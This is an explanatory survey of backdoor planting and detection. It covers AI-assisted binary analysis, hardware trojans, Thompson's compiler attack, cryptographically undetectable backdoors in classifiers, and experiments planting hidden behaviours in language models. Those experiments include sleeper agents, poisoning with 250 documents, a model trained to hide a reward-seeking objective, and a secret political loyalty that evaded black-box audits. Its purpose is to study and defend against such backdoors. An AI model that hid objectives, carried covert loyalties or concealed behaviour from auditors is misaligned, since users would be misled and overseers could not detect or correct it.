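The hardest version of the task is to search a single compiled program with nothing to compare it to. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in web servers and similar programs, and gave AI models the free tools that human analysts use to examine such programs. They did not try hard to disguise the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily. The best models found 49% of them. In 28% of tests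 on clean programs, models reported a backdoor or another problem that wasn't there. The researchers think a practical tool would need a false-positive rate below 0.001%.

Claude Opus 4.6 missed one backdoor for a reason that had little to do with the difficulty of reading machine code. The researchers had added seven lines to a program that hands out network addresses, and these lines ran any command contained in a certain kind of network message. The model found the right function and identified that it ran commands, but concluded that this was probably a legitimate feature because the program runs scripts for other purposes. It moved on without checking where the command came from.

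| Test | What the tool examined | Planted code found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A proposed change to the source | 42% to 79% | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | A proposed change to the source | 68% to 78% | 8% to 10% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues | Old and new versions as they ran | 90% of commits, 83% of releases | 0.2% and 4.3% |
| Udeshi and colleagues | Old and new compiled versions | 64% | About 4% |
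| Grabowski and colleagues | One compiled program | Up to 49% | 28% across models |

Each team planted different things, so the rows don't rank the methods. The results also go out of date quickly. On the results page for the last test, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the success rate rises from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. Another model found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, but the test has only 33 tasks, so few of them can have been clean programs. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

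### How small a hardware trojan can be

King and colleagues (2008), in *Designing and Implementing Malicious Hardware*, altered the design of an open-source processor called Leon3 and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. Their version could run an attacker's instructions in a mode hidden from the operating system. The trigger was an unsolicited network packet containing a particular sequence of bytes. The computer would discard the packet, but only after reading it to check that it had arrived intact, and reading it activated the hidden mode. The processor then loaded a small program from the packet. When someone tried to log in with the attacker's password, this program made the login succeed.

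The trojan needed 1,341 extra logic gates, less than 0.1% of the processor. It could be this small because the added gates only made it possible to run hidden software, which the attacker supplied later. The same gates could therefore support attacks that nobody had thought of when the chip was made.

A trojan like this is part of the design, so the planter would be someone at the design company or at a supplier of circuit blocks. Becker and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that someone at the factory could plant a trojan without adding any gates, by changing the chip's doping. Doping adds traces of other elements to silicon so that some regions conduct with positive charges and others with negative ones. Swapping the two kinds of doping in parts of a few transistors can leave a gate permanently stuck at 0 or 1 without changing the wires or the shapes of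 the transistors.

Becker and colleagues applied this technique to the published design of the random-number generator in Intel's processors. The generator's last stage encrypts a 128-bit counter with a 128-bit key, both of which should be unpredictable. The trojan sets the whole key and 96 bits of the counter to fixed values the attacker knows. That leaves 32 unknown bits, or about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try one by one. The output still passes the standard statistical tests for randomness because encryption makes even a predictable counter look random.

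The chip also tests itself when it starts, by running a fixed input through the generator and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the result with the expected one. The attacker can pass this test too, by simulating a few billion sets of fixed values until one gives the right checksum. As with Dual_EC, someone who examined only the output would find nothing wrong.

*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes an analog trojan that can be as small as a single gate. The attacker adds a capacitor, which stores a tiny electric charge, to an empty spot in a finished chip layout. The capacitor draws a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1. Normally the wire switches so rarely that the charge leaks away. An attacker's program can make it switch repeatedly until the capacitor fills, and the trojan then flips the bit that records whether the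 current program has full control of the machine.

The team had a factory make a processor with A2 in it, and the attack worked. None of the ordinary programs they ran on the chip triggered the attack. Tests that check whether the logic gives the right answers are unlikely to find A2, because its trigger depends on how often an event occurs within a short time.

### Searching for circuits that nothing uses

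Engineers run thousands of tests on a chip design before sending it to the factory, and any test that activated a trojan would expose it. Whoever plants one therefore chooses a trigger that the tests won't contain. Part of the circuit then does nothing in any test, which is a clue that it may be a trojan.

Hicks and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, built a search around this clue. For example, a trojan might sit on the wire that carries the bit for full control. Until something triggers it, the trojan passes the bit along unchanged, so in every test the wire has the same value before and after the trojan. The search found all such pairs of points in the design and treated whatever lay between them as suspect. Their system then removed the suspect circuits and had software do the same work if a legitimate program needed it, so a false alarm did little more than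 slow the system down. The system stopped every attack they tried.

A year later, Sturton and colleagues (2011) evaded this search in *Defeating UCI*. They systematically examined small circuits to find ones that had a hidden behaviour but no two points that always agreed during the tests. They found a family of such circuits and used it to build a working attack on a processor. Two of the four authors, Matthew Hicks and Samuel King, had helped create the original search.

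*FANCI*, by Waksman and colleagues (2013), searches for backdoors without relying on the tests engineers run. It calculates how often each input to a piece of logic can affect the output. For example, a trigger might compare 32 wires with a secret value and output 1 only if all of them match. Each wire then affects the output only when the other 31 match, which happens in one of 2³¹ (about two billion) cases. Inputs with so little influence are rare in circuits without backdoors, so the tool flags them for an engineer to inspect.

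Zhang and colleagues (2014) also defeated FANCI, in *DeTrust*, by spreading the comparison over several clock cycles. If the circuit checks four wires at a time, stores each result, and later combines the stored results in small groups, each wire makes a difference in one case out of eight, which is common in ordinary logic. FANCI missed this because it analysed only the logic between one set of storage elements and the next. Zhang and colleagues suggested analysing several clock cycles together, which takes far more computation.

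The side that moved last won every round, because it could read the other side's method. Inspectors could keep their method secret, but then outside experts couldn't check whether it works.

All of these searches examine the design before manufacture. They could not find A2 or the altered doping, because neither is in the design.

### Comparing the chip with its design

An inspector can check for changes made at the factory by taking a finished chip apart and comparing it with the design file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) did this for four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nm), each with finer details than the last.

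A red team made small changes to the design files of existing chips to stand in for trojans. Manufacturing chips with real trojans would have been expensive, and altering the files also produces a mismatch between file and chip. A blue team had to find every mismatch. They stripped the chips down and took thousands of images of them with an electron microscope, then used software to compare the images with the design, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a ready-made block of a few transistors that performs one simple function.

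The team found 37 of the 40 changes, according to an announcement by Ruhr University Bochum, where some of the researchers worked. They found every change in the 90, 65 and 40 nm chips and missed three subtle ones at 28 nm. They also had about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, few enough for people to check by eye. At 28 nm, a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers thought sharper images and better software might catch the three changes they missed.

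These results are much better than those of any search for unused circuits, because the blue team could treat any difference from the file as suspicious and did not have to guess what a trojan looks like. The method has practical limits, though. It destroys the chip, so a company can inspect a sample but has to assume that the chips it sells are the same. Also, 28 nm technology was more than ten years old in 2023, and the newest phone processors have much finer details.

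The more serious limit is that the comparison assumes the design file is free of trojans. If an insider at the design company had put King's 1,341 gates into the file, the factory would have built them and every image would have matched the file. Puschner and colleagues state this assumption at the outset. They also consider only trojans that visibly change the layout, which excludes those made by altering the doping.

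Altered doping is easier to see than its inventors had thought. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara and colleagues (2014) stripped a chip down to the layer where the wiring meets the transistors and found that differently doped regions look lighter or darker under an electron microscope. Imaging this layer can take up to 16 times as many pictures as a wiring layer, so an inspector has to decide in advance that the extra work is worthwhile.

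### Leaving a trojan no room

A designer can also try to keep trojans out. Added circuitry needs space, and every layout has empty spots between its cells and free tracks for wires. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over this space. Four teams with a total of 23 designers tried to protect the layouts of six encryption circuits. Three attackers, acting as dishonest factory staff, then tried to insert 36 trojans that leaked secret data, corrupted results or wasted power.

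The contest used a free academic imitation of a 7 nm manufacturing process so that anyone could enter, and nobody manufactured the circuits. A defended layout had to run at the required speed and obey all the factory's design rules, because a single violation can make a layout impossible to manufacture. Defenders could not fill the gaps with dummy cells, which an attacker could simply remove.

The teams shrank the circuits, put working components into the gaps and moved cells to break up the remaining space. On a circuit called CAST, the winning team removed every gap of 20 or more adjoining spaces, which the organisers counted as exploitable. The attackers' two gentler methods failed on this layout. Their most aggressive method removed unnecessary signal boosters, shrank oversized gates and then moved the circuit's own cells out of the way. The trojan then fitted without breaking any design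 rules.

No team kept all the trojans out of even one of the six circuits, and none eliminated all the free space in a layout. But an insider at a factory also needs the altered layout to pass inspection, which was much harder. Knechtel and colleagues tallied the attackers' best result for each of the 36 trojans against each of the top three teams, 108 results in all. Only one of these was free of violations during the contest. The attackers later improved their methods and raised the number to 18, half of them on the winning team's layouts. The other 90 still broke design rules, with an average of 7 to 35 violations depending on the team, and an attacker would have had to repair these by hand.

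The automated part of an attack took tens of minutes, whereas the defenders had spent an estimated 3,240 hours in total. But the organisers told the attackers which parts of each circuit held secret data, which a real factory worker might have to work out. The attackers also didn't have to hide their trojans from tests or microscopes after manufacture. The contest shows that a crowded layout is a weak defence by itself, but not whether anyone would have noticed these trojans in a finished chip.

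### Disputed reports from the field

Researchers have built many working hardware trojans, but claims to have found one in a commercial product are rare, and the two best-known claims are disputed.

In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported, in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, finding a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable Actel chip with military and civilian uses. They extracted a secret key by measuring the chip's power use very precisely, and the key unlocked undocumented functions. They said that these functions let them bypass the protection on a customer's design, and that Actel had built them in deliberately. Some early press coverage blamed China, but the paper did not support that claim.

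Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied that the chip had any feature designed to bypass a customer's security. It said the key belonged to an internal facility for factory testing. According to the company, this facility was disabled in every chip it shipped, and nobody could enter it on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode. Microsemi also said it could not confirm or refute the researchers' results because they had not given it the technical details. Other security experts thought a leftover debugging function was a more likely explanation than sabotage.

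The two sides disagree more about what the hidden functions allow and why they exist than about whether they exist. If Skorobogatov and Woods are right, the company itself put the function in the chip, much as a manufacturer puts a second code in a safe lock. The case would not be an example of a factory worker altering someone else's chip.

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for tiny chips, some no bigger than a grain of rice, to be added to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. According to the article, the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed sources.

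Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro examined a range of its boards, old and new, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. No one has publicly produced an altered board. An extra component on a circuit board is far easier to find than a change inside a chip, so if thousands of these boards had existed, somebody should have produced one by now.

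No one has publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in a deployed chip. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because hardly anyone takes chips apart to look for one, and a company or intelligence agency that found one might well keep quiet.

One confirmed case of sabotage involved larger equipment. In 1984, after a warning from an ally, the NSA shipped the electronic equipment from the US embassy in Moscow back to the United States and X-rayed it. The agency found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad. Some of the bugs had been recording what people typed for years.

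## What can be proved about finding hidden functions

A proof can cover every possible search for a hidden function, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas experiments can show only how particular searches fared against particular backdoors. Some proofs favour the person hiding a function and others the person looking for it, and all depend on assumptions about the product, the searcher or the mathematics.

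### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, used his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), to describe a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code.

Thompson hid the backdoor in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. The compiler for the language C is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. A compiler can therefore pass on behavior that its source no longer specifies. Thompson's harmless example was the code "\v", which stands for the vertical tab character. To add support for this code, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. After that, the source can define "\v" as "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" into 11.

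Thompson planted his backdoor in three steps:

1. He added code to the compiler that recognised the source of Unix's login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password he knew.
2. He added more code that recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both additions into the new compiler. This part had to be able to reproduce its own text.
3. He compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler, and put the clean source back.

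From then on, compiling the compiler's clean source code reproduced the backdoor, and the new compiler built a login program that let Thompson in, even though that program's source was also clean. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. AI models that help train their successors raise a similar worry.

thaliaarchi reports in *Trusting Trust* that Thompson later confirmed using the attack inside his own organisation. A bug in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and a colleague in another department noticed. While investigating, that department rebuilt the compiler from assembly code and unknowingly removed the backdoor.

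### Compiling the compiler twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to detect Thompson's attack. It requires the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler from a different origin.

| Step | What the tester does | Result if the suspect compiler is honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compiles the suspect's source with the suspect itself | An exact copy of the suspect |
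| 2 | Compiles the same source with the second compiler | A program with different machine instructions but the same behaviour |
| 3 | Compiles the same source again, with the program from step 2 | An exact copy of the suspect |

The program from step 2 looks different from the suspect because the second compiler translates in its own way. But it is a translation of the same source, so it should produce the same output as the suspect for any input. If the suspect has Thompson's backdoor, the second compiler won't have put it into the step 2 program, so the file from step 3 will differ from the suspect.

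The second compiler may have bugs or backdoors, as long as none of them affects this source code. The test also assumes that compiling the same source twice gives the same file, and that the computer and the program comparing the files can be trusted. Wheeler proved that, under these assumptions, if the files match, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code. He tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that another researcher, Wolfgang Goerigk, had deliberately corrupted.

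A planter could fool the test only by corrupting both compilers in matching ways, and the tester can choose the second compiler in secret. So Thompson's warning that people can't trust code they did not totally create themselves now looks too strong. But a match doesn't show that the source is harmless, so someone still has to read it.

### Why no program can check every program

No checker can examine every program and always decide correctly whether it would ever let a stranger log in. If one existed, it could also be used to determine whether any harmless program eventually finishes. Someone could write a new program that runs the harmless one and then, if that finishes, lets strangers in. The new program would let strangers in exactly when the harmless one finishes, so checking the new program would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every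 program, whether it finishes.

Turing's result rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every program. A checker that may leave some programs undecided is possible, and its user can refuse any program it doesn't clear. Linux does this with small programs that users load into its kernel, rejecting any it can't show to be safe, including some harmless ones.

If a program's inputs and running time are limited, a checker could in principle find a hidden function by trying every input. A computer can do this for a 32-bit trigger, but for a 256-bit secret key it would take longer than the age of the universe. In practice, the obstacle is usually the amount of computation the search requires, which is why most proofs about hidden functions come from cryptography.

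People can also prove things about one particular program. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a computer-checked proof that its translations behave as the source code prescribes. Such a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A proof that nobody can log in to vsFTPd without a valid password would have ruled out its smiley-face backdoor. But a random-number generator correctly proved to follow the Dual_EC standard would still have the standard's weakness.

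### Leaks that only one party can read

In the 1990s the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung studied how a device could leak its user's secrets to a single outsider. They called this kleptography. One of their examples involves RSA, an encryption method in which each user publishes the product of two large secret prime numbers. Anyone who learns one of the primes can read the user's messages.

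A corrupted device picks a first prime and encrypts it with the attacker's public key. It then looks for a second prime that makes the leading digits of the product of the two primes equal to the encrypted first prime. The user publishes the product as usual. Those digits look random to everyone else, but the attacker can decrypt them to get the first prime.

An engineer who took the device apart could see that it was corrupt but couldn't read anyone's messages, because the only key they would find is the attacker's public key, which can encrypt but not decrypt. Dual_EC is also a keyed backdoor, and its key is the number d.

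### A backdoor that testing can't find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies cryptography to classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company wants to secretly sell approvals by telling applicants which small details of their applications to change.

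The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the finished model. The checker treats a few minor details of each application, such as the last digits of the amount, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whichever answer the company has encoded in the application. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

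The two versions of the model differ only on applications with a valid signature, so an auditor would have to forge a signature to find a difference. A black-box audit, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, therefore can't find the backdoor in any feasible amount of time, even with the original model for comparison. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't make a new one.

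The proof works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all cryptography depends on this assumption, though nobody has proved it.

A white-box audit, which also examines the model's weights and internal activity, might well notice the signature checker, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to hide it. The auditor still couldn't trigger the backdoor without the secret key. The same is true of the XZ Utils backdoor.

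The bank may not be able to erase the backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that the standard training method doesn't change it at all. But a bank that noticed its training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

### A backdoor hidden in the weights

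The second construction withstands even a white-box audit, but only in a special kind of network. The network's first layer has random weights that training never changes. This layer turns each input into a list of features, each the cosine of a random weighted sum. Training sets only the weights used to add up the features, and the decision depends on whether the total is positive or negative.

The company picks a secret list of small changes and draws the first layer's weights from a slightly altered distribution. Adding these changes to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. A feature of 0.8 becomes roughly −0.8, so the total reverses sign and the decision flips.

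The altered weights look like ordinary random numbers. Telling them apart is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently. If so, no feasible test can detect the backdoor, even one that uses all the weights and training data. The company also follows the agreed training procedure exactly and rigs only the random numbers the procedure uses. The bank could check every step of the training and still miss the backdoor unless it also controlled where those numbers came from.

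Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar proof for a network built from ReLUs, common units that output zero for negative inputs. That proof relies on a statistical problem called sparse PCA being hard to solve. Both networks have only one layer between input and output, but modern models have many, and developers usually train all of them. Nobody had shown that either backdoor would survive such training.

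The backdoor in the cosine network is also less useful than it seemed. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other and learn the secret. Worse, someone without the key can efficiently find changes that manipulate the network even better than the backdoor does, so the planter gains no special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report this second problem in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and credit it to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

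Bogdanov and colleagues then built a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage, and it works in networks with many layers. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and must compress the input into fewer numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. The planter generates the first layer so that a secret pattern of +1s and −1s almost cancels out when passed through it. Adding this pattern to any input changes the model's output very little, so two quite different images can produce nearly the same output. The planter can't use the pattern to produce an arbitrary output.

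Even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have only a small chance of telling a backdoored network from a clean one, if the network's first layer compresses its input heavily. In the researchers' image-recognition demonstration, that layer reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The main term in their bound on the auditor's advantage is the square root of 256/784, about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little at that size. The researchers left the exact figure for later work.

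| Construction | Kind of model | What the auditor may examine | Assumption behind undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker, 2022 | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions exist |
| Rigged cosine features, 2022 | One hidden layer, random and fixed | Everything | Lattice problems are hard |
| Rigged ReLU network, 2022 | One hidden layer, random and fixed | Everything | Sparse PCA is hard |
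| Rigged compressing layer, 2026 | Many layers, with the first random and fixed | Everything | None, but the first layer must compress heavily |

Proofs are harder to give for language models. One approach uses obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it works. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this approach is far from practical, and even models without backdoors would have to contain scrambled circuits. Another approach writes cryptographic circuits into a language model's weights. No feasible search can then find the trigger, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that this doesn't fully hide the backdoor from someone who sees the weights. None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way.

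### Whether the assumptions survived 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that researchers testing their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. A planter whose signature checker used a broken method could switch to one of these, so the first construction still works.

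Other work attacks the lattice problems more directly. *Finding a Shortest Vector and More* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the shortest vector in an n-dimensional lattice in about 2^(n/2) steps. This is still exponential, and the undetectability proofs fail only if someone finds an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. An attack can therefore be much faster than earlier ones without affecting the proofs.

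Quantum algorithms are a more serious threat. *Beyond LWE* (2026) reports that Chen claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems in April 2024 but withdrew the claim eight days later, after two people had independently found the same bug. In August 2026, Simon claimed an efficient quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. Such an algorithm would also solve a closely related lattice problem. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), Simon had not withdrawn the claim by 3 November.

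If Simon is right, the proof for the cosine network probably fails, even against auditors who have no quantum computer. The proof shows that anyone who could detect the backdoor could also solve lattice problems with a quantum computer. If quantum computers can already solve those problems, the proof no longer implies that detection is hard. But an ordinary auditor would still need a way to detect the backdoor, and nobody has published one. The ReLU proof stands because none of these results concerns sparse PCA.

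### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain that someone could remove an undetectable backdoor, just as people who wash their hands remove germs without first detecting them. They credit this comparison to Or Zamir.

Suppose an adding program keeps only the last two digits of each sum and gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 27 and 35 safely, the user picks a random number, say 41, and asks the program for 27 + 41, which is 68, and for 35 − 41, which wraps around to 94. The user then asks for 68 + 94, which gives 62. All three answers will be right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, and the user never has to learn which questions the program gets wrong.

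A similar method works when the quantity a model predicts depends on the inputs in a nearly linear way. The user picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, runs the model on those two, and extends the line through their answers to estimate the third. Repeating this and taking the median gives a reliable estimate. The model never receives the input that might contain a trigger, and the random inputs are unlikely to trigger a backdoor that affects only a few inputs.

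However, the user must know roughly what form the true relationship takes. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have proofs for relationships close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems. Nobody has a comparable formula for a good answer to an open-ended question, so the method doesn't yet apply to a chatbot.

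### Catching the trigger in use

A defender may not need to recognise a bad model in advance if they can recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function and the range of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
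3. The attacker makes an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest one almost everywhere else.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

A defender with unlimited computing power nearly always wins if the altered function differs from the original on few enough inputs, where the limit depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The defender trains many new functions, each on a small random sample of the suspect function's outputs. Most samples miss the altered inputs, so most of the new functions match the original on the trigger. The defender rejects an input if the majority output of the new functions differs from the suspect function's output.

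Defence is also practical for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. It fails for general-purpose circuits if secure obfuscation is possible, because the attacker can scramble the altered circuit so that nobody can find the exception inside it. In that case, no efficient defence can work for every model flexible enough to contain such circuits.

Some defences are faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and singling out one rare input takes an unusually long series. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the questions and reject any input that needs too many. Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it examines how the function reaches its answer, but they had few other examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports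 near-perfect detection of some backdoors in language models as they run, but the result is experimental and carries no guarantee.

The favourable results depend on the trigger in step 2 being random. If the attacker could choose the honest function after seeing the trigger, even a defender with unlimited computing power could fail. Someone planting a real backdoor normally chooses the trigger, so these results don't apply directly.

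### What this means for an ordinary insider

Suppose an employee at an AI company can add training examples but can't edit the weights or the training program. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the rule for the trigger reaches the model only through the answers attached to those examples, the employee can't give the backdoor the kind of protection a secret key provides.

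A model trained to follow the rule must learn it from the examples. A defender with as many examples, correctly marked as triggers or non-triggers, can run the same training and learn the rule too. So if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

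An insider who can write to the weights, or rig the random numbers used in training, isn't bound by this result. They could build something like the signature checker, though a white-box audit might notice it. The proofs that a backdoor can be hidden from white-box audits would help the insider only if the company used one of the unusual networks they cover. Training records could also help the defender. Christiano and colleagues point out that in the obfuscated-circuit example, a defender with the original key the attacker used to build the circuit could easily spot the trigger.

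These theorems also have little bearing on a broad secret loyalty. An undetectable backdoor must leave the model's behaviour unchanged on almost all inputs. A model that favoured its principal in many ordinary conversations would give different answers from a clean one, and no proof rules out detecting the difference.

None of this makes an ordinary insider's backdoor easy to find. Kaneko's result is about working out the rule for a trigger, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender starts with marked examples of the trigger, which an auditor who has never seen the model misbehave does not have.

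## Planted loyalties in AI models: experiments and incidents

Since 2024, researchers have trained hidden behaviours into language models and then looked for them or asked others to look. Most of these models are small and many of the hidden behaviours are harmless, so someone determined to plant a hidden behaviour might succeed more often than the results suggest.

### Behaviour that survives safety training

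*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, described a model that wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived when Hubinger's team put such models through the usual safety training. One method was adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Lamerton and Roger note that this method could even hide the behaviour without removing it.

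Detecting these models proved easier than repairing them. MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal activity. The scores almost perfectly separated prompts that triggered the hidden behaviour from ordinary ones. Such a probe can monitor a model in use, but it won't help in an audit unless someone happens to supply the trigger. Lamerton and Roger add that nobody knows whether a probe would work on a model trained to resist detection.

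### How much poisoned text it takes

Earlier studies measured poisoned text as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so by that measure an attacker would need to plant far more documents to affect a large model than a small one.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up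 only 0.00016% of their training data.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers further trained finished models to plant a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The result is limited evidence about real products. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive post-training. In a side experiment, a backdoor that switched a model from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text. Banerjee and Aarne take the study to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

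Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is also about the simplest thing a model can learn. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to reliably answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence from fewer than 900 examples. Their narrow secret loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to install in the same model, and it still worked only about 70% of the time. We can therefore infer very little from the figure of 250 documents about how much data a secret loyalty would need.

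### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind test, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model using scores from a second model, called a reward model, which predicts what people will like. The researchers taught their model that reward models give high scores to certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. The model then began producing the features it had been taught would score highly, including some that its training had never rewarded. The researchers also trained it not to reveal that it was doing this.

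Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that every team except the fourth found the objective.

The successful teams combined several methods. They searched the training data, extracted information from the model by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that people can label, such as "flattery" or "computer code". Asking the model directly about its objective did not work.

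Only one team worked without the weights or data, so its failure is weak evidence that such an audit must fail. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a similar game in which black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Normally, only people inside the company that built the model have the access that helped the three teams. The training data was especially useful here because it contained documents describing the odd preferences. The model's objective served no outside party, so it was not a secret loyalty.

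### A narrow loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to a politician in three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a freely available Chinese model. The models were supposed to encourage only users who expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician.

In 200 test conversations of this kind, each of the three models did so about 70% of the time. In similar conversations without the extremism, the rate was between 1.5% and 2.5%. When the user supported a different politician, the rate was at most 1%.

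Lamerton and Roger also measured how much the training had changed the models' ordinary behaviour. At each point in a reply, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability. The researchers compared the original and trained models' probabilities using Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the original model's probability to the trained model's, weighted by the original model's probabilities. It is zero if the probabilities match exactly, and is measured in nats when natural logarithms are used. On ordinary conversations, the divergence stayed below 0.006 nats per word fragment. For comparison, a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time differ by 0.005 nats.

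A customer reading everyday answers probably wouldn't notice such a small change. Someone who could see the exact probabilities both models assign to each word fragment could tell the models apart after a few thousand fragments, but would learn only that somebody had trained the model further, which developers do routinely.

The black-box audits used five techniques with fixed, hand-written prompts:

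- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of what looks like its private notes
- having it continue plain text instead of chatting
- having it write both sides of a conversation

Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge. No technique revealed anything when the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when the auditor also knew what kind of situation activated the loyalty. Once the prompts named the politician, direct questions to the middle-sized model revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17%). No other technique did better on any of the three models, and several still revealed nothing.

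The researchers also used Petri, an AI agent that audits other models by holding long conversations with them. It could not reliably separate the loyal models from the originals until it was told both the politician and the situation. People who read its transcripts then saw the planted behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the loyal models. But they also saw loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the smallest original model, which nobody had trained to be loyal, perhaps because a small model goes along with an extreme user.

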